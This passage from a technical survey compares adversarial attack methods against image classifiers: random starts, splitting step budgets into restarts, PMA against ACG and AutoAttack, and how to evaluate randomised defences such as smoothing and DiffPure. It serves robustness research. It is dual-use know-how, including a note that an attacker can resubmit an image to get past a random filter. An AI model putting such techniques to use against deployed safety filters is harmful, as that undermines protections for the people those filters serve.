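where $\ell_p$ is the size of the change, $T$ is the computing time and $\theta$ sets how much time matters. They built 576 attacks by combining parts of known ones, such as losses, optimisers and random starts, and no single attack was best at every budget. On MNIST, random starts worked badly in the $\ell_0$ norm, because a random start changes many pixels at once and uses up most of the allowance.

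Neither study tested cycle detection, ODI, ACG or Adaptive Auto Attack. The two studies show how to compare methods fairly, but they don't settle whether reusing earlier runs saves computation.

### A random start, or none

Melis and colleagues also compared attacks that start at a random point with attacks that start at the unaltered image, using their four defended CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 images that each network misclassified after the two APGD attacks and after all four attacks, with $\epsilon = 8/255$.

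| Network | APGD attacks, no random start | APGD attacks, random start | All four, no random start | All four, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 32.2 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 41.4 |
| XCiT-L12 | 41.8 | 41.9 | 41.9 | 42.0 |
| ResNet-18 with obscured gradients | 75.6 | 76.7 | 86.5 | 86.3 |

On the first three networks, the random start changed the result by at most one image. On the fourth, it helped the APGD attacks break 11 more images, but this advantage disappeared once Square Attack had run. Each configuration used one random seed, so the 11-image difference may be partly chance.

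This experiment tests whether one run should start at a random point, not how many runs to make. The starting point matters little for a single run, which is unsurprising because APGD's first step is so large.

Averaging gradients over random transformations of the image, called expectation over transformation (EoT), also brought little benefit in the ablation. That result is hard to interpret because turning EoT on probably changed little more than the first gradient. Averaging over 20 transformations should take about 20 times as many passes, but the count for the APGD attacks rose only from 1,440 to 1,447.

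### One run or several with the same total

Xie and colleagues ran the most direct test of restarts at equal compute. Their probability margin attack (PMA) is two-stage margin decomposition with probabilities in place of logits. They gave it 100 steps in total, either in a single run or divided among two or five runs. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Network | 1 run | 2 runs | 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
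| CIFAR-10, first WRN-28-10 | 67.72% | 67.80% | 68.18% |
| CIFAR-10, second WRN-28-10 | 67.33% | 67.35% | 67.65% |
| CIFAR-10, RWRN-70-16 | 71.10% | 71.14% | 71.48% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 52.82% | 52.90% | 53.17% |
| ImageNet, Swin-B | 54.41% | 54.45% | 54.68% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-S | 49.74% | 49.75% | 49.97% |

A single run did best on all six networks, beating two runs by only 0.01 to 0.08 points and five runs by 0.23 to 0.46 points. The first stage uses one term of the margin in odd runs and another in even runs, so a single run tries only one of them. Trying both terms roughly made up for halving the length of each run.

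The result shows that a tester with only 100 steps per image shouldn't split them into shorter runs. Runs of 20 steps leave little time for the attack's two stages. A tester with 2,000 steps per image could make 20 runs of 100, and this experiment can't show whether one run of 2,000 would do better.

Xie and colleagues also compared PMA with Adaptive Auto Attack and ACG on seven CIFAR-10 networks, limiting each attack to 100 steps. PMA gave the lowest accuracy on all seven. Two of the networks have the same pair of figures for the other two attacks, 71.27% and 69.39%. On one of these networks, plain PGD with cross-entropy gave a lower accuracy than either, 68.20%, so that network's row probably contains a copying error. On the other six networks, accuracy under PMA was 0.91 to 0.98 points lower than under ACG and 0.51 to 2.84 points lower than under Adaptive Auto Attack.

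Reusing earlier runs may still be useful despite these gaps. If the 100-step limit applied to each image, it would have stopped Adaptive Auto Attack in the third of its twelve rounds, before dropping images could save much computation.

More surprisingly, ACG did slightly worse than APGD with the margin loss on all six networks with usable results, and came within 0.13 points of plain PGD with the same loss. Yamamura and colleagues had found ACG stronger than APGD on 63 of 64 networks. Xie and colleagues don't state which loss they used for ACG, so the comparison may not be like for like. Still, ACG's advantage may be smaller on newer networks than the original results suggest.

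PMA's speed-up also comes from comparing it with a much slower attack. The supplement to *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* gives 718 seconds for PMA on the Swin-B network and 22,328 seconds for AutoAttack, a factor of 31. Plain PGD took about as long as PMA, at 766 seconds with cross-entropy and 700 with the DLR loss. Any single run of 100 steps is about 30 times faster than AutoAttack. PMA's advantage is that it lowered this network's accuracy on the ImageNet test images to 54.41%, close to AutoAttack's 54.30%, while PGD with cross-entropy left it at 57.26%.

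PMA combined with targeted APGD reduced the accuracy of all 29 networks tested slightly more than AutoAttack did, and took a quarter of the time. This agrees well with Melis and colleagues' finding that the APGD attacks need about a fifth of AutoAttack's passes.

### When the defence is random

The rule that any success counts fails for a network that adds random noise, because chance errors accumulate. If $c$ is the probability that the network classifies a particular image correctly, the probability that it does so $N$ times in a row is

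$$c^N.$$

With $c = 0.99$ and $N = 100$, the probability that all $N$ classifications are correct is only 37%. A tester who classified the unaltered image 100 times, without computing any gradients, would therefore have a 63% chance of counting it as broken.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski et al., 2023) measured this effect on randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Voting makes the result steadier, but even with 100 copies, accuracy fell as attempts accumulated. Repeated attempts had no effect on a version that reused the same noise, because it gave the same answer every time.

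Lucas and colleagues consider this a real weakness of random defences. An attacker trying to get past a filter may be able to submit the same image hundreds of times and need only one success. For that attacker, $c^N$ is the right measure, provided the tester reports $N$ and uses the same $N$ for every defence. But it doesn't show whether an attack has found an input that the network reliably gets wrong. As *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) explains, a random classifier has no fixed set of adversarial examples, so an attack's success has to be measured as a rate.

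The fix is to recheck each result with noise the attack has not seen. *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) runs $n$ copies of the defence with different random seeds and counts an adversarial input as successful only if at least a chosen share $q$ of them misclassify it.

Suppose $n = 20$ and $q = 0.5$, so that at least ten of the copies must be misclassified. An image that the network gets wrong 1% of the time has almost no chance of passing this check, while one that it gets wrong 90% of the time almost always passes. An image with a 40% error rate passes 24% of the time. If ten runs each produce an image with that error rate and the tester checks all ten, at least one passes 94% of the time. To avoid repeating the original rule's mistake, the tester should first choose the most promising result from all the runs, then check only that one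 with fresh noise. This takes 20 forward passes, very few compared with the attack itself.

To handle the noise during the search, Carlini and colleagues recommend averaging over several random draws at each step, so that the result still works on a new draw. They also suggest first fixing the noise to check that the attack can succeed at all, then gradually restoring the randomness.

Fixed noise has its own drawback, because the attack may find an example that works only with that noise. Lucas and colleagues tested DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model. Under APGD, accuracy was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% with two alternating patterns. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from removing the noise. However, the 21-point gap between fresh noise and one fixed pattern could mean that fresh noise was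 hindering the attack, or that the attack exploited the fixed pattern. Testing the adversarial examples on new noise would help distinguish these explanations.

*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* fixed the noise for each attack, which meant the network could no longer fail by chance. Ten runs of 100 steps then lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 54.61% to 54.57%, so restarts added almost nothing.

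Counting misclassifications caused by noise as successful attacks makes a defence look weaker, but a poor attack can more than cancel this out. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) applied AutoAttack to networks that randomly transform their inputs. The networks' accuracy was higher than under an attack designed for the defence, even though AutoAttack counted a single misclassification as a success. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), how to treat randomness in such tests is still disputed.

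### What each method gains, and over what

The table lists separately the savings that come from stopping early, from better starting points and from memory. Gains given in percentage points are further reductions in robust accuracy. They were measured on different networks and with different budgets, so a larger gain doesn't necessarily mean a better method. Each baseline is the closest available match to the same attack without the feature being tested.

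| Source of the gain | Method | Carried forward | Added cost | Measured gain | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Check for success | Nothing | One comparison per step | 25% fewer gradients | PGD that always takes 1,000 steps |
| Stopping | Cycle detection | Hashes of the run's earlier points | Up to 2% more time | 2% to 96% fewer steps, same accuracy | The same PGD, stopping only at success |
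| Stopping | Dropping images in Adaptive Auto Attack | Each image's loss | Sorting the images | 0.08 to 0.14 points on three ordinary defences | The same attack without dropping, 500 steps |
| Starts | ODI | Nothing | Two steps per run | 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 | 20 runs from uniform starts, same number of gradients |
| Starts and memory | Learned directions in Adaptive Auto Attack | Ten signs from other images | Almost none | 0.04 to 0.15 points on three ordinary defences | ODI with random directions, 500 steps |
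| Starts and memory | Continuing from an earlier attack's output | The altered image | Almost none, apart from the search for a sequence | At most one image in 500 on all but one defence | A sequence that restarts from the original image |
| Memory | APGD | Best point, last move and record of the loss | Almost none | 0.8 points with cross-entropy | PGD with momentum and a fixed step size |
| Memory | ACG | Previous gradient and search direction | Almost none | Lower accuracy on 63 of 64 networks, usually by a point or less | APGD with the same loss, runs and steps |
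| Memory | DSNGD | All of the run's past gradients | Memory for the gradients | 1.3 and 1.4 points on two ordinary CIFAR-10 defences | PGD with 2,000 gradients |
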